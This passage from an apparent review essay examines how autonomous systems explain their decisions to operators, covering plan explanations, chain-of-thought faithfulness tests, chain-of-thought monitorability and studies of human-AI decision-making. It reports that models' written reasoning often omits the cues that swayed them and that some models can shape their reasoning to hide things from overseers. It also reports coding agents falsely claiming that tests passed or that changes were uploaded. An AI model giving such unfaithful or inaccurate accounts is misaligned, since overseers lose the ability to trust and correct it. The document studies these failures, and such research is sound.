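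The same study shows what it costs to avoid explanations by making plans that people expect:

| Route | Average number of map corrections needed | Average cost of the route |
|---|---|---|
| Best on the robot's map | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Best on the commander's map | 0 | 16 |

The route the commander expected had about three times the cost of the best one, though the exact ratios don't mean much because the averages come from different mixes of maps. In this setting, a few corrections were a much more efficient way to avoid surprise than cognitive congruence. When the route was already the best one on their own map, participants still asked for an explanation about a third of the time.

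### When the machine's model is wrong

Model reconciliation treats every difference between the two models as a gap or mistake in the operator's model. That is correct for the squall but not for the buoy.

Suppose the operator asks why the aircraft is inspecting the contact. Her June chart shows a buoy 40 meters away, so in her model the contact has about a 3% chance of being a raft, and the aircraft should stay in its lane. The aircraft's March chart has no buoy, so the aircraft puts the chance at 62%. Deleting the buoy is the smallest correction to her model that makes the detour the best plan, so the software would tell her that there is no charted object near the contact. This is a perfect explanation by the formal definition, but it replaces her true belief with a false one.

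To produce that message, the software would need a copy of the operator's model, which includes the buoy. It would already have the information the aircraft lacks, but would have classified it as her error. A better design would show her the disagreement and where each version came from, so she could see that her chart is three months newer. Chakraborti and colleagues allow for further dialogue in which the human corrects the robot, but their algorithm changes only the human's model.

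In practice, the software usually has to estimate what the operator knows. If it assumes that she also has the March chart, it won't find any disagreement about the buoy and won't mention the buoy. "There is a squall on the southern route" is the smallest sufficient explanation, but it also omits her best reason to doubt it, which is that the weather map is 50 minutes old. Giving a source and date with each correction would make the explanation longer but would let her check it.

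Replanning with constraints doesn't require a model of the operator, but it doesn't catch the error either. If she asks for a plan that skips the contact, the software will compare the two plans using the March chart and show her that she would give up a 62% chance of finding a raft. Krarup and colleagues recognize that a user may conclude that the planner's model is deficient and keep her own plan, but this operator can do that only if she already suspects the chart.

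### Several reasons or one

Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Autonomy*, studied how much detail to give operators of underwater vehicles. Radio contact underwater is poor, so the software often can't determine for certain why a vehicle is doing something. An expert watched mission recordings and talked through the possible reasons for each behavior, which the researchers arranged in a decision tree. When an operator asked a question in a chat window, the software found the reasons that fitted the data so far and gave each a confidence rating.

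For example, a vehicle might spiral upward to get a GPS fix or to reach a safe depth for its next leg. One group of participants saw all the possible reasons in detail, a second saw only the likeliest reason in detail, and a third saw all the reasons in brief. Each group consisted of seven people who worked with such vehicles, and each person watched three videos. These are their average ratings out of 7:

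| Explanation | "Helps me understand how the vehicles work" | "Helps me understand what they were doing" |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, in detail | 5.05 | 5.57 |
| One reason, in detail | 4.81 | 5.19 |
| Several reasons, in brief | 5.57 | 6.14 |

The brief list scored significantly higher than the other two. In one video, the likeliest reason changed as more data arrived. Participants who saw only one reason must have thought the software had reversed its conclusion, while the others had seen the second reason from the start. The search aircraft could likewise list "life raft, 62%; debris or other object, 38%" instead of only the likelier of the two.

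These participants were experts who rated their understanding of the vehicles at more than 6 out of 7 before they began, so the detail may have told them little they didn't know, though beginners might need it. Winikoff proposes that the interface keep a model of what each user knows and use it to filter answers, but as with model reconciliation, this means guessing what the user knows.

Another way to shorten an answer is to tailor it to a contrastive question. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) worked out how belief-desire-intention programs can do this. In one example, an agent gets coffee from a kitchen that it needs a staff card to enter. When asked why it fetched its own card, it gives six reasons, including that a colleague with a coffee machine wasn't in her office, but when asked why it did that instead of borrowing a card, it gives only two reasons, that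 it had a card and that it preferred using its own. In 1,000 randomly generated programs, full explanations grew with the complexity of the decision, but the typical contrastive explanation stopped growing once the full one exceeded about ten reasons.

He then tested such explanations on 104 people recruited online, who read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. They saw full explanations, contrastive ones or none. Those who saw contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than those who saw full ones, by about half a point on a five-point scale, but felt they understood the machine better in only one of the six scenarios.

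Full explanations did no better than none, and in two scenarios people who saw them were significantly less confident that the machine had done the right thing than people who saw no explanation. Winikoff suggests that long or complex explanations may reduce trust. The machines in the scenarios behaved correctly, so this lower confidence was misplaced. But because none of them behaved badly, the study can't show whether explanations help people notice mistakes.

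Contrastive explanations can also fail when they address an alternative the person never expected. In one scenario, participants were told why the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of tossing it. Most had probably never expected it to toss the pancake, and they preferred the full explanation, which included the fact that the pancake was ready to flip. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) similarly argues that the alternative should reflect the person's own reasoning. The safest approach is to let the operator name the alternative.

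The ratings in these studies measure how much people think they have learned, which may differ from how much they have actually learned. Langley and colleagues suggested a more objective test of whether an explanation worked, in which people predict what the agent will do in new situations, but none of these experiments used it. Sado and colleagues cite research by Hase and Bansal that did test prediction and found that the explanations people rated as good were not necessarily the ones that helped them.

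### When to explain

Explaining every action would overwhelm the operator with messages. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did unexpected things, such as opening the dishwasher before collecting the cups. Each extra point of surprise on a five-point scale multiplied the odds that a person wanted an explanation by 3.3. For example, if half of the people at one level of surprise wanted an explanation, about three-quarters would want one at the next level.

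The participants also rated different kinds of explanation. They found it most useful to be told the circumstance behind the action, for instance that the robot can't open the dishwasher while holding the cups. This kind of explanation scored 4.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for a long list of the robot's beliefs and about 1.5 for naming just the action or the overall goal. "Inspecting contact 31" would probably score just as low if it were used to explain why the aircraft left its lane.

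Wang and colleagues propose that the robot keep a list of the actions a user expects to follow each action. If the next action isn't on the list, the robot explains it and adds it to the list, so the same sequence won't trigger an explanation again. This would work in a kitchen, but it is risky for someone supervising aircraft. An aircraft might leave its lane first to inspect a raft and later because of a fuel leak. Both departures are the same action, so it wouldn't explain the second. The list should record reasons as well as actions.

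Explanations need particular care when a system changes its goal. Dannenhauer, Floyd and colleagues, in *Explaining Rebel Behavior in Goal Reasoning Agents*, imagine a delivery drone that abandons its package to airlift a car-crash victim to a hospital. An operator who sees only the drone's position might suspect a fault or a bad route. Comparing routes won't help her, because she first needs to know whether the drone is still trying to deliver the package.

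They also compare explaining during the mission with explaining afterwards. Explanations during the mission can correct misunderstandings one at a time, but they may tempt the operator to question every small deviation. If she has to wait until the end, she may have dozens or hundreds of questions, or may decide the drone is untrustworthy and stop using it. An explanation of the decision to inspect the contact can't wait for a debriefing, because by then the operator can no longer cancel the detour.

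### Putting the answer into words

So far the operator has had to phrase her question in a form the planner can process, but a language model can translate for her. In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation*, Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues (2026) use language models to identify what kind of question the user is asking, convert its subject into formal logic, and turn the formal answer into ordinary language. Planning software computes the answer. Separating translation from planning would be useful even if the language model could plan well, because other software can check the planner's formal answer.

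Their system explains conflicts between goals by finding minimal unsolvable subsets, which are sets of goals that no plan can achieve together, although dropping any one of them makes the rest achievable. Suppose the search aircraft can do any two of these but not all three: inspect the contact, finish its lane before dark, and land with its full fuel reserve. If the operator has asked for the inspection and the full reserve, and now asks how to finish the lane too, the formal answer is to give up either the inspection or the full reserve. The language model might phrase this as "You'd have to skip the contact or land with less fuel."

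Translation can introduce errors in both directions. If the model's answer included only the option to skip the contact, the operator would think she had no other choice. If the model mistranslated her question, she might get a correct answer to a question she hadn't asked. The display can reduce the second risk by showing her the software's interpretation of her question. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues used fixed sentence templates instead, because their military and energy-industry customers wanted to avoid varied wording.

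People may also not know what to ask. In a pilot study for the conversational system, ordinary users often struggled to think of questions and asked only a narrow range of them, so Fouilhé and colleagues added a language model that suggests some. For the search aircraft, a good suggestion would be "Which charts did the aircraft check, and how old are they?", because an operator who doesn't suspect the chart is unlikely to think of that herself.

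## Whether the account given is the reasoning used

In Fouilhé and colleagues' conversational system, planning software computed each answer and the language model only put it into words, so other software could check the answer. A neural network that makes the decision itself produces no formal answer to check. The operator needs to know whether the account on her display describes the reasoning that produced the decision or only sounds as if it does.

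An account is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, and plausible if it convinces its reader. It can be one without the other. Suppose the raft detector has learned to respond to choppy water, because most of the rafts in its training images were in choppy water. The account "Warm object, about the size of a life raft" would be plausible but unfaithful. "Choppy water to the left of the object" would be faithful but sound absurd. It would also be more useful, because it would show the operator that the detector has learned the wrong thing.

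### ELIZA and the fluent machine

Fluent language can make an account more plausible without making it more faithful to the reasoning used. Zacharias and colleagues illustrate the danger with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s that imitated a psychoanalyst. It matched patterns in what people typed and substituted words, so it might answer a statement beginning "I am" with a question beginning "How long have you been". ELIZA understood none of the conversation but fooled many of its "patients". When people can't see how a system reasons, they may credit it with abilities it doesn't have.

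Zacharias's 2016 slides say that a human-like manner reduces transparency, and they include lifelike avatars and facial expressions in this as well as glib conversation. The 2019 volume repeats the warning but describes such a manner as "too much transparency". The slides' version makes more sense, since a human-like manner shows the operator nothing about how the machine works. The volume also cites Walsh's proposal that autonomous systems should identify themselves at the start of any interaction. That would keep an operator from mistaking a machine for a person, but she may still believe the machine's account.

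Today's language models, unlike ELIZA, can do much of what their fluency suggests. This makes their accounts of their own reasoning harder to judge, because a model can get those accounts wrong even when it is right about the world.

### Where accounts come from

For a network that classifies images, engineers can color each part of an image by how much a small change there would alter the network's score. This heat map comes from the network's own calculations, so it is tied to the decision. But it shows only where the network is sensitive. If the map highlights a warm shape in a thermal image, the network may be responding to the shape's size, temperature or outline. The map can also miss parts of the image that the decision depends on, because it tests only small changes. If an object is far warmer than it needs to be for the network to recognize it, making it slightly cooler won't affect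 the score, and the map may stay dark there.

Engineers can instead build a simpler model that imitates the network. They make many variants of an image, record the network's score for each, and fit a short rule to the results, such as "warm and between 2 and 4 meters across". Because they fit the rule only to the network's outputs, it may use different features even if it agrees with the network on 95% of test images. The other 5% may well include the unusual contacts that an operator most wants explained.

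Some systems learn by trial and error to maximize a reward. If designers split the reward into parts, the system can learn to forecast each part separately and choose the action with the highest total. Suppose it forecasts 8 points for finding survivors if the aircraft inspects the contact and 3 if it stays in its lane, and the detour loses 2 points for fuel and delay. Inspecting totals 6 points and staying totals 3, so the system inspects. The display can truthfully attribute the detour to the chance of finding survivors, because these numbers determined the choice. But they don't show why the network forecast 8 points, and the reason could still be the choppy water.

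Agents built on language models often write a chain of thought, which is reasoning in ordinary text that the model produces before it answers or acts. This text becomes part of the model's input, so it can influence the decision, but the decision may not depend on it. An account that the model writes after acting is less closely tied to the decision, since it can't have influenced the action.

Robots and self-driving cars can use one model to produce both a sentence such as "slowing for a pedestrian" and the commands to the brakes. If the model computes the commands from the sentence, a different sentence would produce different commands. If it computes both from the same internal signals, the car could brake for a shadow while the model outputs "slowing for a pedestrian." Researchers often treat the text as an explanation anyway. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that, of 27 recent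 papers on autonomous systems that used chains of thought, 17 presented them as a way to make the model interpretable.

### Changing one factor at a time

The basic test of faithfulness has two parts. The tester first changes a factor that the account names and checks whether the decision changes. The tester then changes a factor that the account doesn't name. If the decision changes this time, the account left out a factor that mattered.

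Suppose a language model decides whether the search aircraft should inspect a contact. It has the contact's measurements and the mission notes, which include a remark that the rescue coordinator expects to find the raft in the east. The contact is in the east. The model's account is "Inspecting because the contact is the size of a life raft." Engineers then run the decision in a simulator, 20 times for each version:

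| Version | Runs in which the aircraft inspects the contact |
|---|---|
| Original (contact 3 meters across, remark in the notes) | 18 of 20 |
| Contact 12 meters across, remark in the notes | 17 of 20 |
| Contact 3 meters across, no remark | 3 of 20 |

Making the contact four times as wide had almost no effect, so its size was not the reason. Removing the remark kept the aircraft in its lane most of the time, yet the account never mentioned the remark. The account therefore fails both halves of the test. Because of the omission, the coordinator might also take the aircraft's detour as independent support for the hunch that caused it.

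The engineers need repeated runs because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that researchers therefore shouldn't treat a single run as definitive. It also notes that asking a model to explain itself can make its answers worse, so the engineers should ask for an account in every version or in none.

An account can pass this test and still be unfaithful, since engineers can change only the factors they think of. They can also wrongly fail an account if two factors would each have been enough, because changing either one leaves the decision the same. The test also needs a simulator and time, so the operator can't run it while the aircraft is turning. She has to rely on tests run before the mission, which show how often the system's accounts are faithful but not whether this one is.

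Written reasoning needs further tests because it can mislead in several ways. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, match three faults with tests:

- The model may have settled on its answer first and made up the reasoning to fit. Researchers look for this by adding a cue, as with the coordinator's remark, and checking whether the reasoning acknowledges it.
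- The model may need the extra computation that comes with writing, while the words themselves don't reflect that computation. Researchers cut or corrupt the text and check whether performance falls as it should.
- The exact wording may carry information that a reader can't see. Researchers paraphrase the text, and if performance falls although the meaning is the same, the wording was doing hidden work.

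### How often models mention what swayed them

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested whether the chains of thought of 12 reasoning models with downloadable weights reveal when a cue has influenced an answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a cue and then with a cue pointing to a wrong answer. When a model switched to that answer, another model judged whether the chain of thought presented the cue as something the answer depended on. The chain of thought did so in 69.7% of 10,276 switches. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and had little to do with their size.

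A second method searched for telltale phrases and counted any match as an acknowledgment. If it found none, it used a panel of models to classify the text.

| Cue | Switched answers | Acknowledged, according to the judge | Acknowledged, according to the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
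| Data attached to the question includes an answer key | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading software expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer by unauthorized access | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

How often the reasoning acknowledges the professor's opinion depends heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. The reasoning almost always mentioned the professor, but in nearly half of the cases the judge didn't think it presented the opinion as a reason for the answer. A model might mention the opinion and then construct a separate argument for the same conclusion. Similarly, the aircraft's account could mention the coordinator's remark without revealing that the remark had determined its decision.

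The lowest figure, for the supposed earlier answer, is less certain than it looks. Models switched answers in only 650 of the 5,976 runs with this cue. In some of those 650, the model might have switched on a second try anyway, in which case the cue had no influence to acknowledge.

An operator may not see the reasoning at all. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged the cue in about 87.5% of their chains of thought but only 28.6% of their final answers. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, acknowledged it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its answers. Some vendors also withhold the raw reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives users of its reasoning models only a summary. A display based on the answer or the summary could therefore omit a factor that appeared in the model's reasoning.

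Models also make up justifications when nobody has planted a cue. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes a test in which researchers asked models, separately, whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Sometimes a model answered yes to both, or no to both, and gave a coherent argument each time. Preliminary evidence suggests that the models lean toward yes or no and then find arguments to match. The rate of these contradictory answers reached 13% for one model in commercial use, but was 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on.

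### Unfaithful or incomplete?

A short account has to leave things out. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that cue tests mistake such omissions for unfaithfulness. A cue can shape every step of the written reasoning without being named in it. In that case, the text still describes how the model reached its answer, but leaves out the cue that influenced it.

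They measured this by swapping the reasoning. Let *p*(input, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the cued answer, for a given input and a given chain of thought. Then

direct effect = *p*(with cue, old reasoning) − *p*(no cue, old reasoning)

indirect effect = *p*(no cue, new reasoning) − *p*(no cue, old reasoning)

The model wrote the old reasoning without the cue and the new reasoning with it. Suppose the aircraft's probability of inspecting the contact is 0.15 with neither the remark nor the new reasoning, 0.30 with only the remark, and 0.70 with only the new reasoning. The remark's direct effect is 0.15 and its indirect effect is 0.55, so most of its influence passes through the text. An operator could then find the weak step in the argument and reject it without knowing about the remark.

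Zaman and Srivastava found significant indirect effects in several models, even when the reasoning never named the cue. In many settings, replacing such reasoning with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of the cases that the cue test had counted as unfaithful, so the text had mattered at least where the answer changed.

Another of their results is harder to interpret. When they sampled 16 chains of thought per question from one small model, at least one mentioned the professor for about 90% of the questions. They take this as a sign that single accounts are often just incomplete. But the model that checked for mentions was unreliable, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real when the researchers read the accounts themselves. Such errors add up over repeated samples, so a checker that wrongly reported a mention in 5% of accounts would find at least one in 56% of batches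 of 16. Errors probably don't explain the whole result, because two other kinds of cue showed little increase.

The difference between an incomplete account and a false one matters to engineers, who would fix them differently. It matters less to an operator who reads one account and has a minute to decide. If the account leaves out the factor she would have objected to, she makes the same mistake whether it is incomplete or false.

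### What the laboratories disclose

Davies and Bearman reviewed what the leading American developers had published by October 2026. OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is substantially harder to monitor than that of its earlier models, and that the model can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind said Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its past models, although its reasoning remains legible and informative. Anthropic's tests still find unfaithful reasoning, but less of it in its more powerful models. Some models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, which could help them hide things from their human overseers.

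None of the three developers publishes a full set of faithfulness tests, and the tests they do publish use different methods. A company choosing a model to run its drones therefore can't compare the developers' figures.

### Plans that agents abandon and reports they write

Coding agents provide the best evidence so far from real work. A developer gives the agent a task, and it reads and edits files, runs commands and then writes a report. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what agents planned, did and reported in 5,851 sessions with real developers.

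The agents abandoned an average of 27.7% of the steps they had said they would take, so a developer who read only the plan would have had a wrong idea of what the agent did. These departures were not a sign of bad work, since developers were no more likely to correct the code when an agent had departed further from its plan.

The reports mentioned 9.4% of the agents' actions, which is less bad than it sounds because the researchers matched each claim to at most one action. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so a typical report couldn't score above 7%, even if one claim truthfully summed up a dozen edits.

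The researchers also tested whether reports drift back toward the plan. They sorted planned, executed and reported steps into types, such as reading a file or running a command, and calculated

repair = (share of the report that matches the plan) − (share of the report that matches the log)

where steps match if they appear in the same order. If an agent planned to read, write and run, but only read and wrote, and then reported all three, its report matches the plan completely and the log by two-thirds, for a score of 0.33. The score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55.

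Part of that correlation follows from how the score is defined. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan is also in the log, so the score can be positive only when the agent has departed from its plan. The correlation alone therefore can't show how strongly agents' reports favor the plan.

Individual cases are more convincing. One report stated that all tests had passed, although the agent had only searched the test files and never run them. Another stated that the agent had uploaded its changes, but the log contained no upload. The researchers also checked 99 claims that were hard to match automatically and found support in the log for only 36. This rate can't be generalized to all claims because they deliberately sampled difficult ones.

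Newer models may describe their work more honestly. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarized Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5, reports a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work for that model, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But even an honest summary can omit an action that a developer would have questioned.

### Reasoning that the task requires

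METR, a group that evaluates AI models, argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) that written reasoning can still be useful when it isn't perfectly faithful. The paper suggests thinking of it as a scratchpad. A person can choose between two familiar restaurants without writing anything down, and any reasons she gives may be made up afterwards. But if she multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper, the paper probably shows how she did it, because few people could do it in their heads. METR thinks a model's reasoning on tasks that are hard to do without writing may be informative enough for monitoring.

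*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a result in which monitors found it harder to detect a cue that mainly affected a model's final answer than a condition that shaped the steps leading up to it. Many questions in cue tests need only a short answer, so a model can adopt the cue's answer without working anything out. Planning a route within limits on fuel, weather and radio coverage may require the model to write out more steps, and the operator might learn more from reading them.

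There is evidence that a model's stated reasoning and explanations are useful. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), models predicted other models' behavior better after seeing their explanations. For the best models, the explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions, and reasoning traces gave similar results. The predictors were language models, so people might benefit less or more.

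Reading an agent's reasoning can make a monitor worse at catching violations. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports on a simulated security test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which a monitoring model missed 19% of an agent's violations when it had only the action log and 51% when it also had the agent's full reasoning.

The scratchpad argument also weakens as models learn to do more without a scratchpad, as GPT-6 Astra has. Some experimental models go further and reason in internal states that they never turn into words, although no leading developer has confirmed releasing one. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) tested whether monitors could work from text reconstructions of those hidden steps. After extra training, the monitors matched a detector that read the model's internal activity at spotting when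 the model relied on a hint in math problems, but they fell short on other questions.

### Logs that the agent doesn't write

An operator can also check an agent's account against a record that the agent had no part in writing. In the coding sessions, the surrounding software logged every command as the agent issued it, which is how Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could tell that nobody had run the tests. An aircraft's flight recorder works the same way, and the linked records of rule-based and planning systems also include the reasons.

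If the log shows that a language-model agent opened the mission notes, engineers can be sure that it had the coordinator's remark, but not that the remark affected its decision. To find out, they would have to rerun the decision in a simulator without the remark, using the log to identify exactly which other inputs to restore.

Such logs are tedious to read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose a display that links each claim in a report to the action behind it and flags any claim about a result that no action verified. "All tests pass" would carry a warning if the log contained no test run. On the search aircraft, "contact identified as a buoy" would link to the close-up image, and if the camera never took one, the operator would know to send the aircraft back.

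### Making the stated plan drive the action

Designers can avoid much of the problem by making the system act on the account it gives. Young describes a method called Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and other software runs the program to get the answer. The program is a faithful account of how the system produced the answer because the answer comes only from running it.

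The search aircraft could work similarly. The language model would write a plan in a fixed format, such as "inspect contact 31 by the northern route, then resume the lane at the point of departure", and the flight software would carry out that plan and accept no other commands. The operator would read the same instructions that control the aircraft, so the plan couldn't differ from what the aircraft was about to do.

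This works only for tasks that designers can express in such a format, which they could do for routes and search patterns but hardly for recognizing a raft in an image. The plan also doesn't show why the model wrote it. If the coordinator's remark had influenced the model, the plan would still send the aircraft east without mentioning the remark.

A system that has to follow its stated plan also needs a way to change it. The coding agents dropped more than a quarter of their planned steps with no apparent harm. An aircraft that couldn't depart from its plan would fly past a raft it hadn't expected to find. The flight software could let the model change course only after it submits a new plan, so that the operator sees the detour on her display before the aircraft turns.

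## Experiments on explaining single recommendations

Even a faithful explanation of why an aircraft left its lane is useful to the operator only if it helps her decide whether to let it continue or call it back. Most tests of whether explanations help people decide have used simpler kinds of advice. Each participant sees a case, such as a product review or a photograph, and a machine's answer, and some also see a reason for that answer. All participants then give their own final answer, and the researchers count how often it is right.

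### The camouflaged soldier

Zacharias and colleagues cite one of the earlier experiments as an example of transparency that works. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) asked people whether a camouflaged soldier was present in slides of terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post. An automated aid also gave its answer. Across three studies, participants initially trusted the aid. After seeing it make mistakes, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless someone had explained why the aid might err. The explanation increased their trust and reliance, "even when the trust was unwarranted".

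That helps a designer whose good product has a bad reputation, but it isn't calibration. Explaining why an aid sometimes errs makes its past mistakes easier to forgive, but doesn't necessarily help anyone spot the next one. Knowing that warm debris can set off the raft detector improves an operator's decisions only if she can also tell from the image whether a given contact is debris.

The Air Force volume also mentions the Explainable AI program at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The program covered explainable models, interfaces and the psychology of explanation. By 2020 several groups were testing whether the products of such research improve people's decisions, using systems that had learned from data.

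### When person and machine are equally good

In many early studies, people did better with a machine's advice and explanations than alone, but worse than the machine did by itself. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the machine's advice and explanations, while the machine alone was right 87% of the time. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found the same pattern in all eight of the earlier results they compared. When a machine is that much better than its users, anything that makes them agree with it more often will raise their scores, whether or not they understand the explanation.

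A fairer test of an explanation compares advice that includes it with the same advice without it. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) made this comparison in an experiment with binary choices, and found that the machine's predictions tended to help people but that adding explanations gave no further benefit.

Bansal and colleagues also chose tasks on which people and the machine were about equally accurate, so that each could correct the other. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school entrance test. The machine was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. In the review tasks, the bonus for high accuracy required a score above 90%, so nobody could earn it just by copying the machine.

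People helped by the machine did better than either people or the machine alone on all three tasks, but adding explanations to the machine's answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy on any of them. On beer reviews, unaided participants scored 82%, those who saw the machine's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw the words that had most influenced the answer scored 88%.

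That average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the machine's answer tended to make people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Suppose explanations make people one percentage point more accurate on the 42 of 50 reviews that the machine gets right, and five points less accurate on the eight it gets wrong. People gain 0.42 of a correct answer and lose 0.40, so their overall score barely changes even though they accept more of the machine's mistakes.

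Book reviews were a partial exception. When the machine misjudged a review, people who saw an explanation were about five points more accurate than those who saw only the machine's confidence. Most people could recognize these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the machine less after seeing a few obvious errors.

Poor explanations weren't the main problem, since accuracy was no better even when a researcher picked out the most convincing phrases by hand. For the logic questions, people wrote all the explanations, including an argument for each wrong answer in the same tone and style as the arguments for the right ones. Participants who received wrong advice therefore also received a competent argument for it, as the user of a fluent language model might. Participants still liked the handmade explanations. On beer reviews, 70% of those who saw one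 version of them found the machine's help useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence.

### Pooling the experiments

Three reviews have combined many such experiments, and a fourth covers newer systems. The first two compared advice plus an explanation with advice alone. They express the difference in standard deviations, which measure how much participants' scores vary.

| Experiments pooled | Extra benefit from the explanation (standard deviations) |
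|---|---|
| Schemmer, 2022: 11 comparisons | 0.07 (plausible range −0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2026: all 68 comparisons | 0.09 (plausible range 0.01 to 0.16) |
| Haag: studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Haag: studies with some risk of bias | 0.11 |
| Haag: studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 |

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had fewer than a thousand observations for this comparison, and its result was inconclusive about whether explanations helped or hurt. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had 7,706 participants, enough to detect a very small benefit. In the beer experiment, participants' scores had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, so a benefit of 0.09 standard deviations would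 be about half a percentage point.

Even that may overstate the benefit. Haag rated each study on criteria such as whether researchers had assigned people to groups properly and reported all their results, and weaker studies tended to find larger benefits. The benefit did not differ significantly between explanations that highlighted important features, showed similar examples, or described what would have changed the machine's answer.

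*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a broader review, pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that had measured people alone, the machine alone and the two together. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Teams that received explanations did not perform significantly better or worse than teams that didn't. This is weaker evidence about explanations than the other two reviews provide, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in many other ways.

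Their most useful finding for an operator is that the combination tended to beat both partners when the person was the better of the two, and to do worse than the machine when the machine was. One group of researchers had used the same interface and the same machine accuracy for several tasks:

| Task | Person alone | Machine alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
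| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it. A participant who knows birds can see from the picture that the machine has the wrong species, but hardly anyone can recognize a fake hotel review, which makes it hard to judge the machine's advice about one.

Most of these experiments predate today's language models. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, uses AI agents to find and pool new experiments on generative AI as they appear. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35. Unlike before, people gained more from working with the AI in experiments where it gave explanations.

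This result doesn't show that language models have finally made explanations work, although they may have, since they can answer in ordinary language. It comes from comparing different experiments, and the researchers tested many such factors without correcting for the number of tests. They call the analysis exploratory and say that it doesn't establish causes. The gain is also relative to people working without AI, so an explanation could raise it just by persuading people to accept advice from a machine that is better than they are at the task. The analysis covers people who perform a task together with an AI system, which may be quite different from supervising an agent that works for hours by itself.

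### The cost of checking

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people who accept bad advice are often making a reasonable choice about effort. They have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as doing the task.

As in the earlier rule for accepting advice, *p* is the chance that the advice is wrong and *A* the cost of accepting it if it is. Let *s* be the effort of solving the problem alone and *v* the effort of verifying the advice with the help of the explanation. A simple version of the argument compares three strategies:

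accept unchecked: *pA*

solve alone: *s*

check, and solve alone if the advice fails: *v* + *ps*

This assumes that people who solve the problem themselves get it right, and that a check always reveals a mistake. Suppose the task is to find the way out of a maze, the machine is wrong 20% of the time and a wrong answer costs 10 points. The machine explains its answer either by highlighting its path or by describing the path in words ("left, up, right, up"). With invented but plausible amounts of effort, the costs are:

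| Maze | Accept unchecked | Solve alone | Check a highlighted path | Check a written path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Large | 2 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

In the small maze, people can easily find the exit themselves, so the explanation changes nothing. In the large maze, accepting the machine's answer unchecked takes the least effort until the machine highlights its path, which makes checking even easier. A written path takes too much effort to follow, so people can be expected to go back to accepting the answer unchecked.

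Vasconcelos and colleagues tested these predictions with mazes in five studies with 731 participants. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI picked the right one 80% of the time, slightly less often than people did in pilot tests. The explanation highlighted the AI's path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. In the first study, highlighting the path made people accept fewer wrong answers in the largest mazes (50 squares across) but not in the smallest (ten). In other studies, explanations reduced these mistakes more when the explanations were easier to check, and people accepted fewer wrong answers when correct ones paid more.

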